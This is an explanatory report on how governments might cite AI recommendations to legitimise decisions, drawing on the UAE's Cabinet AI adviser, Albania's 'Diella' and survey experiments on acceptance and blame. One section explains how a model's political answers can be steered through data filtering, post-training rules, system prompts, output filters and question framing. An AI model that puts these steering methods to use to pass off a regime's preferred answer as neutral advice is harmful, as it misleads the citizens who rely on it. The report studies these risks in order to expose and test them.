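# How governments could use AI advice to justify their decisions, and how AI models can be shaped to serve those in power

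## What it means to justify a decision by AI, and where a model can be influenced

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to apply rules, predict how people will behave, and draft text and proposals. An AI recommendation is a computer system's proposal for a decision that a person or body then takes. Rulers have long sought advice from experts and commissions, partly to help them decide and partly to help them defend the decision afterwards. AI advice can serve both purposes. A minister who cites it can tell the public that the proposal came from a source with more information than any civil servant and no stake in party politics.

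The strength of that defence depends on whether people accept, and should accept, a decision because an AI model recommended it, and on whether the regime (the people and institutions that hold state power, elected or not) can influence the recommendation. Citing a model is more useful to a regime that can influence its answer, because the regime can then get an outside endorsement for the policy it already wanted. But each practice can occur without the other. A town council may cite a model that nobody has tampered with, and a government may bias the chatbots its citizens use without ever citing one to defend a policy.

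### Legitimacy

Legitimacy can mean that a government's decisions are rightful or that people accept them as rightful. In the descriptive sense, a government is legitimate if people believe it has the right to rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) summarizes the sociologist Max Weber's classic account, which traces this belief to tradition, faith in the rulers, or trust in the legality of the political order. In the normative sense, a government is legitimate only if its power meets some standard of justification, whatever people believe. Philosophers disagree about what needs justifying. John Rawls thought it was the use of coercion, while Joseph Raz thought it was the claim to authority, which a state can make successfully, and so rule in fact, without having the right to rule.

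A survey can measure whether people believe an institution has the right to decide (descriptive legitimacy), but not whether it actually has that right (normative legitimacy). Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that people are especially likely to misjudge this right when computers help to decide, because people seldom re-examine an institution they deal with every day, the companies that own the systems often keep their workings secret, and automation makes decisions seem more objective than they are.

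People can accept a government's decision for several reasons. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which depends on who had a say, from output legitimacy, which depends on how good the result is. Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput legitimacy, which depends on how the government reached the decision. If a city cuts its least-used bus routes, residents may accept the cuts because they elected the council that approved them (input). They may also accept them because the council published the passenger counts, heard from the neighbourhoods that could lose a route and applied the same rule everywhere (throughput), or because the remaining buses run on time and the fare hasn't changed (output).

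Now suppose the council announces that an AI system recommended the cuts. The announcement can add to output legitimacy, since the system supposedly knew more about passengers than the councillors did, and to throughput legitimacy, since a machine has no personal stake in any route. It adds nothing to input legitimacy, because no resident gained a say. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, report that scholars often let good results offset weak participation, or strong participation offset poor results, but that a good procedure makes up for neither, while a bad one can discredit both. By that reasoning, a council that relied on the machine's impartiality would badly weaken its case if residents learned that the council had settled the answer in advance.

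It is less clear how much people value a say for its own sake. In *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Engel (2026) describes a laboratory experiment he ran with two colleagues. Students earned money at a tedious task and owed 30% of it as tax, which went to organisations on a list of ten. They could pay to replace a random choice of recipient with some form of vote. The more their own vote counted, the more they paid for it and the more honestly they paid the tax. But most also expected, correctly, to find the other participants' choices acceptable. Engel concluded that they wanted a say mainly to steer the money. A donation game is very different from an election, but if the finding holds outside the laboratory, a government that could convincingly promise good results from AI might lose less by offering people no say than democratic theory suggests.

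### Rules, scores and language models

Officials and journalists use the word AI for very different things. The simplest is software that follows fixed rules. Engel mentions the traffic light, which replaced the policeman at the crossroads. A program that refuses a benefit to anyone above an income limit works the same way. Somebody wrote the rule, and anyone with access can read and dispute it.

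A statistical score is a number assigned to a person or a file, such as the chance that a tax return hides something. Its makers fit the calculation to past cases. COMPAS, made by the American company Northpointe, scores the risk a defendant poses, and judges can use that score when deciding whether to hold the person before trial. The choices of what to predict and where to set the threshold for flagging someone are political. Whoever sets the threshold decides how many harmless people the system may wrongly flag in order to miss fewer dangerous ones, and Stone and Mittelstadt point out that reasonable people disagree about that trade-off.

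A language model is an AI system that developers train on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a request. Unlike a score, a model can answer questions on subjects as different as bus routes and a border dispute, and give reasons for each answer. This makes it far better suited to justifying decisions, because its output reads like an adviser's memo. It is also harder to inspect than a score. In Engel's view, running experiments is effectively the only way to learn how the most capable models reach their answers.

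Any of these systems can either decide or recommend. A traffic light decides, since no official stands between the signal and the driver. COMPAS recommends, and the judge makes the order and can reject the recommendation. In practice, the difference depends on how often officials reject the system's advice, and people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Stone and Mittelstadt therefore count partial automation as an exercise of power too. They argue that COMPAS gave Northpointe influence over detention that had previously belonged to the state, even though the judge still made the final decision. A recommendation is more useful than an automated decision to a politician who wants protection from blame, and some governments have given AI advisers an official seat.

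### The points of influence, in order

A chatbot's answer depends on a long series of earlier choices, from what text exists in the world to how the question is worded.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection, much of it from the web. What the model learns is stored in its weights, the numbers that make up the model and are included in every copy. Developers largely collect whatever text is available, so anyone who can fill the web with text in a given language has some influence over every model that learns from that text. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, note that this can happen without the developers' knowledge, and they worry about text from state-controlled media.

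Next, developers filter the text. They remove duplicates, adult sites and junk, using lists of blocked words and web domains or classifiers, which are programs that sort text by kind. The same tools can remove a historical event or a point of view. Ball and Hackemann rate this as the deepest form of control and the most expensive. A model cannot reproduce facts that were missing from its training text unless someone supplies them later, but only an organisation that controls the whole training process and has very large computing resources can filter the text this way.

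*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examines three families of models whose developers had published their training data. It measures how far samples of that text support or oppose eight policies, such as a larger welfare state or stricter migration rules, and tests the models with statements on the same policies. The average correlation between the positions in the text and the models' answers was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match, and it was already strong in most of the models right after pretraining. However, each correlation rests on only eight policies, and none of them can show that changing the text would change the model. The collections of text leaned in the same directions even though developers had filtered them differently, and varied mainly in how strongly they leaned. Those developers were filtering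 for quality, so this finding is almost no evidence of what a government could achieve by selecting for loyalty.

A model fresh from pretraining only continues text. If a user asks for the capital of France, it may respond by asking for the capital of Germany (Timoneda, 2026, *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*). Developers therefore add a further stage, post-training, which sets how the model answers, what it refuses and what values it expresses. They first train the model on examples of requests with good answers; about a thousand can be enough. Then people rank several answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the developers adjust the language model towards answers that the second model predicts will rank highly.

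The people who rank a model's answers need rules for what counts as a good answer to a political question. The American developers OpenAI and Anthropic publish such rules for their models. Whoever writes the rules or picks the rankers can favour a side. Ball and Hackemann judge that this takes far less computing power than pretraining, though later training can more easily undo the result. Ordinary post-training data already leans left. Ceron and colleagues found that it contains a smaller share of political documents than pretraining text (about 2.5% against 5.4%). But left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by four to six times, compared with roughly two times in pretraining text.

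The remaining controls don't change the weights. A system prompt contains standing instructions that the operator, the company or agency running the service, gives the model before the user writes anything. Rewriting it costs almost nothing and takes effect at once. Researchers disagree about how much it can influence a model's answers. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) used system prompts to tell models to answer as a left-wing or right-wing political consultant, then asked them 200 yes-or-no questions. Most models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, changed few answers, and a longer prompt that spelled out positions on nine topics had little more effect. Two newer models, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, shifted markedly. Putting example questions with politically loaded answers in the user's message had more effect than the system prompt.

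Many of the models whose answers barely changed were small or old, and yes-or-no answers can't show slant in tone or emphasis. Timoneda also cites work by Bućan and colleagues that found the opposite. When the system prompt included a political persona, the persona determined the answers, not the choice of model. It isn't safe to rely on current models to resist a determined operator.

Operators can also add filters that block requests before they reach the model, or that change or withhold answers before the user sees them. This control is shallow because it doesn't change what the model knows, but it requires no retraining, and an operator can add or remove a filter in an afternoon.

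A government that cannot influence a model in any of these ways can still choose which model to consult. Engel and his colleagues gave four models three versions of a moral dilemma in which one person's death would save five. All four models' answers favoured pulling a lever to save the five more often than human participants' answers did. Anthropic's Claude seldom gave answers that favoured pushing a man off a bridge or giving up one patient for five others, while the other three models usually did. The team then instructed the models to reason from duties or from consequences. Google's Gemini changed its answers readily, while Meta's Llama hardly changed them at all. These cases are simplified, but an official could run such tests in private and pick the model whose answers best suited the policy.

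The same official also writes the question, and its wording can change the answer. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on contested policies, using rival terms such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed which side a model supported in 16.9% of matched pairs for the seven open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and in 4.2% for the three closed models. Rival terms rarely mean exactly the same thing, so part of the shift may be a fair response to a slightly different question. Building a political assumption into the question shifted answers even more.

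The language of a question can also affect a model's answer. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model asked about the disputed Aegean islands may draw more heavily on documents that take Turkey's side if the question is in Turkish, and on documents that take Greece's side if it is in Greek. Timoneda cites an audit by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot refused to answer 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19% in English.

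Developers disclose only part of what they do, and Timoneda observes that an outsider usually cannot tell which step produced a given answer. A resident who hears that AI recommended the bus cuts knows even less, unless the council also publishes the model's name, its instructions and the exact question it was asked.

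## Governments that have given AI an official seat

A council may cite a chatbot to lend authority to a single decision, but the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Albania have given AI systems lasting official positions, as a Cabinet adviser and a minister respectively. How much these titles mean depends on what the government claimed about the system, what legal power came with the title, who built and controlled the software, whether outsiders can read its advice, and what happened after the announcement.

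### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE is a federation of monarchies, and voters do not choose its Cabinet. In June 2025 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced on X that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the Cabinet in January 2026, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member*. It would also join the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal bodies and government companies. The Dubai Media Office said in *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle with focus on foreign trade* that the system would support decisions, analyse them in real time, give technical advice and make policies more efficient.

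The word "advisory" suggests that ministers still decide. But Sheikh Mohammed didn't explain when they have to consult the system, whether they must record a decision to reject its advice, or who is responsible if the advice turns out badly. He also didn't name the system's developer.

In April 2026 the government set a much larger goal, for half of its sectors, services and operations to use agentic AI within two years. Agentic AI systems carry out a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. Sheikh Mohammed described AI as an "executive partner" that would support decisions, improve services and evaluate the results, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. He added that the government would assess ministers partly on how fast they adopted the new approach. That gives ministers a personal reason to follow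 the system's advice, because one who regularly rejects it may look slow to adopt AI.

The government then renamed the Ministerial Development Council the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development. Its chair, Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, also oversees the agentic AI programme. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council*, the council reviews the policies and laws that federal bodies submit, advises the Cabinet on them, and supervises the adoption of AI across the federal government. A team under each minister sets the ministry's targets and indicators for the shift to AI, according to the Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. Ministers whose assessment depends on adopting AI therefore lead the teams that choose how to measure the success of that adoption.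 In June 2026 the government also created a Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data, which Ata (2026) describes as the lead body for this work in *New federal body to lead UAE's AI and digital government agenda*.

On 2 September 2026 the UAE launched the Cabinet AI Advisor, a working system of 32 AI assistants for ministers. The assistants analyse policies and legislation, estimate their effects, compare how other governments handle the same problem and make recommendations, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE launches 32 AI Cabinet advisers to support government decision-making* (2026). They also track whether ministries carry out the Cabinet's decisions. It is unclear whether the Advisor is the National AI System under another name or a separate system. On the same day the Cabinet approved a procedure for issuing decisions with the support of the Advisor and agentic AI, with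 the aim of making decisions quickly and keeping work going without interruption. This procedure could matter more than the 32 assistants, because AI might begin to draft decisions rather than only comment on them. The government has promised to keep it within "a governed framework" but has given few details. In November the government launched a platform called FedAI, which it promoted as a step towards the "fastest, most efficient government", according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026).

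None of these announcements includes an actual recommendation, an example of advice that ministers rejected, or a policy that changed because of the system. One of the Advisor's core principles is to keep the matters before it confidential. Cabinets everywhere keep their papers private, so secrecy alone is not a sign of manipulation. But if a minister claims that the AI's advice supported a policy, nobody outside the government can check whether it did, or how the minister worded the question. In *Emirati experts* (2026), an article from the state news agency WAM, the Emirati AI policy specialist Sultan AlRaeesi welcomes the Advisor but calls for clear rules on transparency, validation and accountability.

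So far the UAE's leaders have used AI to advertise the quality of their decisions in general, which is a promise of output legitimacy. In these announcements they have not defended any particular policy by citing the system's advice, though the arrangement would allow them to do so at any time.

### Albania

On 11 September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister who would make public tenders "100 percent free from corruption". The state's purchases of goods, services and building work had produced one scandal after another, and the mayor of the capital, Tirana, was in jail on corruption charges. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reports Rama's argument that nobody could bribe or intimidate Diella. According to Dawn's *‘Minister’ generated by AI addresses Albania’s legislature*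 (2025), he announced that AI would take over all decisions on tenders.

Diella had launched that January as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. By September it had handled 972,000 interactions, and 36,000 documents carried its digital stamp, according to a government web page that JavaNews quotes in *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which runs the state's computer systems, built Diella. Microsoft helped, as the Associated Press reported in Courthouse News' *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption*. This experience doesn't show that Diella could judge bids for a motorway, which is a different job from guiding someone to a birth certificate.

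The presidential decrees gave Diella no powers of its own and made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Rama had to give the avatar, a woman in traditional dress, his own speaking time so that it could address parliament on 18 September, according to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*. The speech included a complaint that critics had caused hurt by calling the minister unconstitutional. Rama has also called Diella "my daughter" and praised its loyalty, in contrast to officials who favour their relatives and clients, according to Start Magazine's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI*. But loyalty to the prime minister could conflict with judging tenders neutrally.

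Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant parts of the decrees. They argued that the president had invented a new ministerial structure and given Rama responsibilities with no basis in the constitution. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) sets out the main steps:

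- The court can review general rules at the request of members of parliament, but these provisions applied only to Rama and created no new powers or structures.
- The members could not bring the case as a dispute over who holds which powers, because they had not identified any power of their own that the decrees took away.
- Diella is an AI platform with no legal personality, and the decrees did not appoint it to the Council of Ministers.

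The court therefore never ruled on the merits of the opposition's complaint, but it added that technology cannot create, enlarge or transfer public powers. It also said that officials remain responsible for what they do with AI and cannot use it as an excuse.

Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They thought the court should have decided the merits, because a minister must be a human being who carries political and legal responsibility. They also rejected the idea that calling Diella a minister was only a matter of image, according to the news report *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026). The judges disagreed over whether an official title can breach the constitution when it carries no legal power. The majority confirmed that Diella's title carried none and so found nothing to strike down, which let the government keep it. The dissenters thought the title itself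 conflicted with the law on how the government is organised. Their position seems closer to how the title worked in politics, since Rama's announcement depended on people taking it seriously.

In March 2026 the Russian news site 72news.ru wrote that the Albanian president had sent parliament a new list of ministers in February with no candidate for AI minister. This omission doesn't show that Rama dismissed Diella, because Diella was never legally a member of the Cabinet and had no seat to remove from the list. The government's website still described Diella as minister of state for AI in May. Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) confirms that the October ruling left the decrees in force.

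There is no public evidence that Diella has awarded a tender. The court described it as a tool for processing procurement data faster and identified no contract that Diella had decided. Brojka (2026), in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, a policy paper for the pro-European organisation European Movement Albania, concluded from public information and enquiries that AKSHI planned to buy a different AI system for procurement. AKSHI had not answered her questions about how the government would buy and monitor such a system. Brojka reports that 2024 amendments to the procurement law allow AI to help draft tender documents, support electronic auctions, pause or restart a tender after a complaint, and monitor contracts, but she doesn't list choosing the winner among the permitted uses. She regards Rama's announcement as political communication bordering on public relations. The computer specialist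 Besmir Semanaj told Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, that nobody had shown publicly that Diella had become an autonomous decision-maker.

Rama's claim weakened further in December 2025, when a court put senior AKSHI officials under house arrest while prosecutors investigated alleged corruption in the agency's own tenders. According to Start Magazine's summary of reporting by the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard*, the suspects include the director general and her deputy, and investigators believe that officials used threats and illegal tricks to steer contracts to friendly companies. These are allegations about the agency's purchases, not about Diella's answers. But Rama had promised that software would take human dishonesty out of procurement. The people who controlled that software were now suspects in a procurement case, and even an incorruptible program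 offers little protection if the people who maintain it can be bribed.

Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice the avatar uses, has also sued, claiming €1 million in damages. She says she signed a one-year contract in December 2024 for the e-Albania assistant only, and learned about the minister while watching Rama's presentation on television. The government calls her claim baseless. Shehu also notes that Diella won an award for government innovation at a summit in Dubai in February 2026, chosen from more than 1,500 entries. The government had not yet shown that Diella had affected any tender.

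### The Department of Government Efficiency

In the United States, expectations of future AI may have influenced the government even though no AI system received a title. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was Elon Musk's project to cut back the federal administration under President Donald Trump. In Programmable Mutter's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, the political scientist Henry Farrell summarises an argument from his longer paper with Cosma Shalizi. They believe speculation about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI able to do nearly all intellectual work as well as people can, helped inspire DOGE.

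Farrell and Shalizi argue that many accounts of AGI treat a bureaucracy as a chain of command whose main problem is that the lower ranks fail to carry out the leader's priorities. Someone who accepts that view and expects AGI soon can easily conclude that AI will let the leader carry out those priorities without the officials, and so see mass cuts as preparation for a better system. They add that DOGE tried to use language models and AI agents for many open-ended tasks, often with very poor results.

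Unlike a minister citing an AI recommendation, a government can use this kind of justification when the AI has recommended nothing or doesn't exist yet, as long as it seems close enough to make experienced staff look unnecessary. It is also harder to disprove than Rama's promise, because someone who expects much better AI next year can dismiss this year's failures.

It is unclear how much the belief contributed to the cuts. Farrell and Shalizi stress that the cuts had many overlapping causes, and Farrell doubts that Russell Vought, a leading figure in the campaign against the federal bureaucracy, was reading online manifestos about machines. People who wanted a smaller or more obedient state had reasons to cut it anyway. Stronger evidence that the belief mattered would be internal plans that based the number of job cuts on the work officials expected AI to take over, or a comparison showing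 deeper cuts where they expected AI to do more.

Farrell contrasts DOGE with other reformers who also want a faster, more capable government, but who would give civil servants more freedom to respond to the public and correct policies that aren't working. The two groups may buy similar software, but they disagree about whom officials should answer to. If officials should answer only to the leader, their power to object is a defect that AI can fix, but if they should also answer to the public, replacing them with AI removes a source of information and a check on the leader.

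### Ukraine and Russia

Ukraine is testing AI analysis of government decisions without giving the software an official title. Channel 24's *Майбутнє без помилок* (April 2026), based on an interview with acting minister Oleksandr Borniakov, describes a trial by the Ministry of Digital Transformation. The system analyzes a decree and produces a table of its likely effects. The table lists who would benefit, whether the state, a particular financial or industrial group, or a single company, and rates the effect on citizens and businesses as positive, neutral or negative. For example, it might flag a decree that would help business but harm ordinary people.

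Such a table can expose a favour to a well-connected company, so a government that only wanted an endorsement would have little use for it. The ministry says a human will always make the final decision and admits that the results are not yet fully reliable. Eventually, it wants the prime minister and the speaker of parliament to receive an AI briefing on every bill and Cabinet decision before final approval. Including the speaker would at least show the analysis to someone outside the Cabinet. Citizens would gain much less if the briefings went only to those two people, since the government could publish the flattering ones and withhold the rest.

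The ministry has also suggested that AI could draft versions of the state budget. An official might ask for one that produces 2% growth, keeps military spending at its current level and raises soldiers' pay. People would then have made the main political choices before the model began. Presenting the result as the AI's budget would hide who chose to protect military spending and who left pensions out of the request.

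Russia's government has rejected the idea of an AI minister but plans to use AI widely. In March 2026 Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko argued that a minister must make decisions almost by the second and that AI should help people decide, never decide for them. But he also compared AI to an extra employee who works around the clock and never falls ill, and said it improves decisions and reduces human influence on them. According to 72news.ru, he planned to introduce AI as widely as possible in the government's central staff by the end of 2026. His objection to an AI minister therefore does not really limit the use of AI advice to defend decisions. An unnamed system in a government office may attract less scrutiny than Diella did, because its opponents have no decree to challenge.

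### Testing the governments' reasons

The governments have sensible reasons for using AI. The UAE wants faster and more accurate decisions, lower costs and better services. Supporters of its approach say AI can help ministers see how a transport policy, for example, affects the economy, sustainability, infrastructure and society. Albania wants less corruption. Ukraine wants to know who benefits from a decree while there is still time to change it, and its ministry says officials used to wait up to two weeks for statistics. AI could deliver any of these benefits, and a government could check whether it does with fairly ordinary methods.

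Speed is the easiest benefit to measure, but faster decisions are not necessarily better. To test accuracy, the UAE could record each forecast by the Cabinet AI Advisor before ministers decide, along with a forecast by civil servants working from the same documents. An independent body could compare both with the results a year or two later. It should include cases in which ministers rejected the advice. If ministers followed the advice only when it supported what they already wanted, good results from those policies would be weak evidence that the system influenced them. Sensitive papers could stay sealed for a few years, as long as the government could not alter the forecasts in the meantime.

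Albania could test Rama's claim by introducing an AI check in a randomly chosen half of similar tenders. It could then compare the two halves on the number of bidders, the price against the official estimate, the share of contracts going to the same few companies, and the complaints that reviewers uphold. Fewer corruption cases would be weak evidence, because undetected corruption produces no cases. The test would also have to cover the whole process, because an official who can no longer choose the winner may still write the requirements so that only one company can meet them.

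Ukraine's test could be simpler. Some time after a decree takes effect, analysts could check whether the companies listed as winners in the AI report gained, and whether the report missed any others. They would also need to check decrees that the system cleared, because a system that flags few companies will make few false accusations even if it misses many real winners.

Albania is not yet ready for such a test. Brojka found that the 2024 amendments neither explained how AI in procurement would benefit the public nor named the institution responsible when a system fails, and she concluded that the promised reduction in corruption was unsubstantiated. She also warned that if developers don't remove rigged tenders from the training data, a model may learn to favor the companies that won them. The government could then present this favoritism as a machine's impartial judgment.

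## Whether people accept a decision because AI recommended it, and whom they blame

Researchers have mostly used survey experiments to test whether people find a decision more acceptable because AI recommended it. They write several versions of a short text about a decision, show each version to a randomly chosen group and compare the groups' answers. These experiments measure only whether people accept a decision, which is called descriptive legitimacy.

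### An experiment on the EU budget

In *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, Starke and Lünich came close to testing an arrangement like the UAE's Cabinet adviser. In April 2019 they showed 572 members of a German online panel about 250 words on how the European Union (EU) distributes its annual budget, with a pie chart of the result. Only the last paragraph of the text differed between the three groups. One group read that EU politicians decide alone, as they do now. The second read that an AI system would decide alone, and the third read that the system would suggest decisions for the politicians to pass.

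Everyone then rated three kinds of legitimacy on five-point scales. Input legitimacy covered whether citizens like them had a say. Throughput legitimacy covered whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate. Output legitimacy covered both whether the process could achieve goals such as better transport links and whether the respondent accepted the decision.

| What respondents rated | AI alone, compared with politicians alone | AI suggests and politicians decide, compared with politicians alone |
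|---|---|---|
| Citizens' say (input) | 0.49 lower | 0.26 lower |
| Fairness of the process (throughput) | 0.35 lower | no clear difference |
| Achieving the goals (output) | 0.22 lower | no clear difference |
| Accepting the decision (output) | 0.35 lower | no clear difference |

AI on its own did worse than politicians on every measure. When AI only advised the politicians, most ratings were about as good as those for politicians alone, but none was clearly better. Starke and Lünich had expected AI to improve the output ratings, because earlier experiments had found that people considered algorithms' decisions fairer. Respondents also felt that citizens had less of a say when AI advised the politicians, even though the same politicians still made the decision. That rating was already low for politicians alone, at about 1.9 out of 5.

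If these results carried over to the council that cites AI to defend its bus cuts, the council would gain nothing and might lose a little. But each group had only about 190 people, so the study could easily have missed a gain of a tenth of a point. The panel also wasn't representative of Germany, since its members take part unpaid, out of interest, and 59% of the respondents had a university-level education. Respondents knew that the AI arrangements were imaginary. In 2019, more than three years before most people had used a chatbot, they probably took "an AI system" to mean something much less capable than people would now.

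### Trust in AI and acceptance of its decisions

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found in six experiments that ordinary people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This may not hold for a government budget, which divides money between people who want different things and which nobody can opt out of. The participants were making estimates and forecasts, which turn out to be right or wrong, and they were free to ignore the advice.

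Opinion polls are an even weaker guide. Starke and Lünich cite a 2019 survey in which 25% of Europeans favoured letting AI make important decisions about running their country. *Is it too soon to automate policy?* (Lago, 2021) reports that a year later, 51% favoured cutting the number of parliamentarians and replacing them with an algorithm. Support for AI government is unlikely to have doubled in a year. The later question also proposed having fewer politicians, which may have appealed to people more than the algorithm did.

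General attitudes also vary with social position. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of surveys, reports that 47% of business and government executives were enthusiastic about AI decision-making, while confidence among manufacturing and service workers was 35%. The people who announce such systems may therefore overestimate how welcome they will be. In research the review describes, general information about AI ethics hardly changed citizens' trust or their support for a policy. Their existing privacy concerns and their trust in the government or in AI were better predictors. A government that people already distrust probably can't gain their trust by publishing AI principles.

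Acceptance also depends on the task. In *Support for AI in Public Administration*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara found that people in Britain and Japan were relatively open to AI for routine administrative work. That includes helping someone get a birth certificate, as Diella did, but not choosing which region gets a hospital.

Trust can rise even while people feel they are losing influence. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) describes an experiment in which British participants read about the use of AI in tax, welfare and bail decisions. Texts about efficiency gains raised their trust in government but lowered their sense of control. Texts that also described the risks lowered both. The researchers measured sense of control by asking participants whether they agreed with statements such as "decisions that affect my life are made by anonymous forces beyond my control". A government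 that polled only on trust would have missed the loss of control, which resembles the drop in input legitimacy in the EU experiment.

### People who lose by the decision

People who read about the EU budget in a survey lose nothing as a result. Governments most need acceptance from people who do lose something from a decision, such as a farm subsidy, and those people can react differently from onlookers.

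In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) ran an online experiment in which people affected by a decision about redistributing money could choose whether a human or an algorithm made it. According to Neuroscience News' *People Prefer AI in Fairness-Related Decisions*, the experiment had more than 200 participants from Britain and Germany, and over 60% preferred the algorithm. Yet participants rated its decisions as less fair and less satisfying than a person's. People could therefore welcome a government's plan to use an AI adviser and still dislike what it recommends. The sums in an online experiment are much smaller than a pension, so people might react more strongly to a real loss.

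How people judge an algorithm also depends on the official they would otherwise face. *Bureaucrat or artificial intelligence* (Gaozhao, Wright and Gainey, 2024) reports an experiment in which people preferred officials from racial minorities to AI. This preference was especially strong among minority respondents, who may have expected such officials to understand their situation.

*Power in the Loop*, a conference paper from August 2026, reports nearly the opposite preference in China, where many people had reason to fear officials. It concerns the Health Code, which combined an algorithm's assessment of each person's COVID-19 risk with intervention by officials. Respondents judged an order to quarantine when they were confident that they posed no risk. They were less likely to call the order reasonable if officials had taken part in the decision than if a computer model had made it alone.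 Ethnic minorities, women and people registered as rural residents were especially likely to see the fully automated decision as more legitimate. Members of the Communist Party tended to prefer human involvement, perhaps because they could expect favours from officials. The paper's abstract gives no sample size, so the result needs confirmation. But the pattern is plausible, and it suggests that promising a human will always make the final decision, as Ukraine's ministry has, may reassure people who expect officials to be fair but worry people who don't.

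The Health Code also suggests what can happen when people discover that officials have influenced a supposedly automatic result. Residents of Zhengzhou accused local authorities of changing people's codes to stifle dissent. One resident whose code officials had wrongly changed for three days filed a petition against the provincial health committee. Even the nationalist commentator Hu Xijin warned that misuse of the codes could threaten the legitimacy of the government's campaign against the virus.

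Experiments in which a government says a language model recommended its policy appear to be rare. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay (2026) instead used AI to help people hear one another. An AI interviewer asked people about their personal experiences of policy issues, and an interactive display then showed those experiences next to the predicted support for each policy. All 181 participants faced decisions that went against their stated preferences, but using the display raised their trust and made the decisions seem more legitimate.

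The AI recommended nothing, so the benefit probably came from other people's experiences rather than from a belief that AI knew best. For a government that wants the losing side to accept a decision, this approach looks more promising than citing an AI recommendation. It is also open to abuse, because whoever runs the display can choose whose experiences it shows.

### Who gets the blame

A government may also want AI advice so that it can blame the AI if a policy fails. In 2020, after lockdowns had disrupted schooling, Britain used a statistical method to set pupils' exam grades. The grades caused a public outcry, and the prime minister, Boris Johnson, blamed a "mutant algorithm". Helen Margetts, director of the public policy programme at the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre for AI, told Lago that the method had done more or less what policymakers asked of it, but that it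 was "a good way of blaming something other than the policymakers".

Johnson's phrase suggested that the method had turned into something its makers never intended. If Margetts is right, the instructions were at fault, and the people who gave them were responsible for the grades. She also feared that such language would make people distrust AI. If it does, the more often ministers blame an algorithm for bad results, the harder it will be for them to present the next one as a reliable adviser.

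The exchange doesn't show whether the public believed Johnson. American researchers tested the general idea in 2021 and 2022, with more than 4,000 people across three samples. In their story, a judge gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then causes an accident that kills a pedestrian. In some versions the judge decides alone. In others the judge either follows an algorithm's recommendation of probation or rejects its recommendation of prison. The first two samples also included versions in which a probation officer advises the judge.

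Following the algorithm's advice didn't reduce the blame a judge received. In the first two samples, a judge who followed it was blamed slightly more than one who decided alone, by about 9% of the scale. Overruling it added about 6%. In the last sample, both differences were in the same direction but too small to distinguish from chance. Respondents also blamed the algorithm, but this didn't reduce how much they blamed the judge. Whether the advice came from the algorithm or a probation officer made no clear difference to the judge's blame.

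Many respondents thought the judge should have relied more on personal judgement. The researchers believe this explains much of the extra blame for following the algorithm, but they warn that this part of the analysis is fragile. When the judge overruled the algorithm, the respondents who trusted experts most assigned about a third more blame than those who trusted them least. An official whose voters trust experts therefore has some reason to follow the algorithm. But the story covers only one kind of mistake. People might react differently to a judge who jails a harmless person on an algorithm's advice, and it would be harder to prove that the judge was wrong.

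Other experiments have found that AI advice gives decision-makers some protection from blame. In one set of scenarios about courts, hiring, admissions and health care, participants held a person less responsible for an apparently biased decision if AI had contributed to it. Advice from a human reduced responsibility by about as much. These results conflict with the judge experiments on whether advice reduces blame at all, but neither set suggests that AI would protect a minister from blame better than a human adviser or a commission would.

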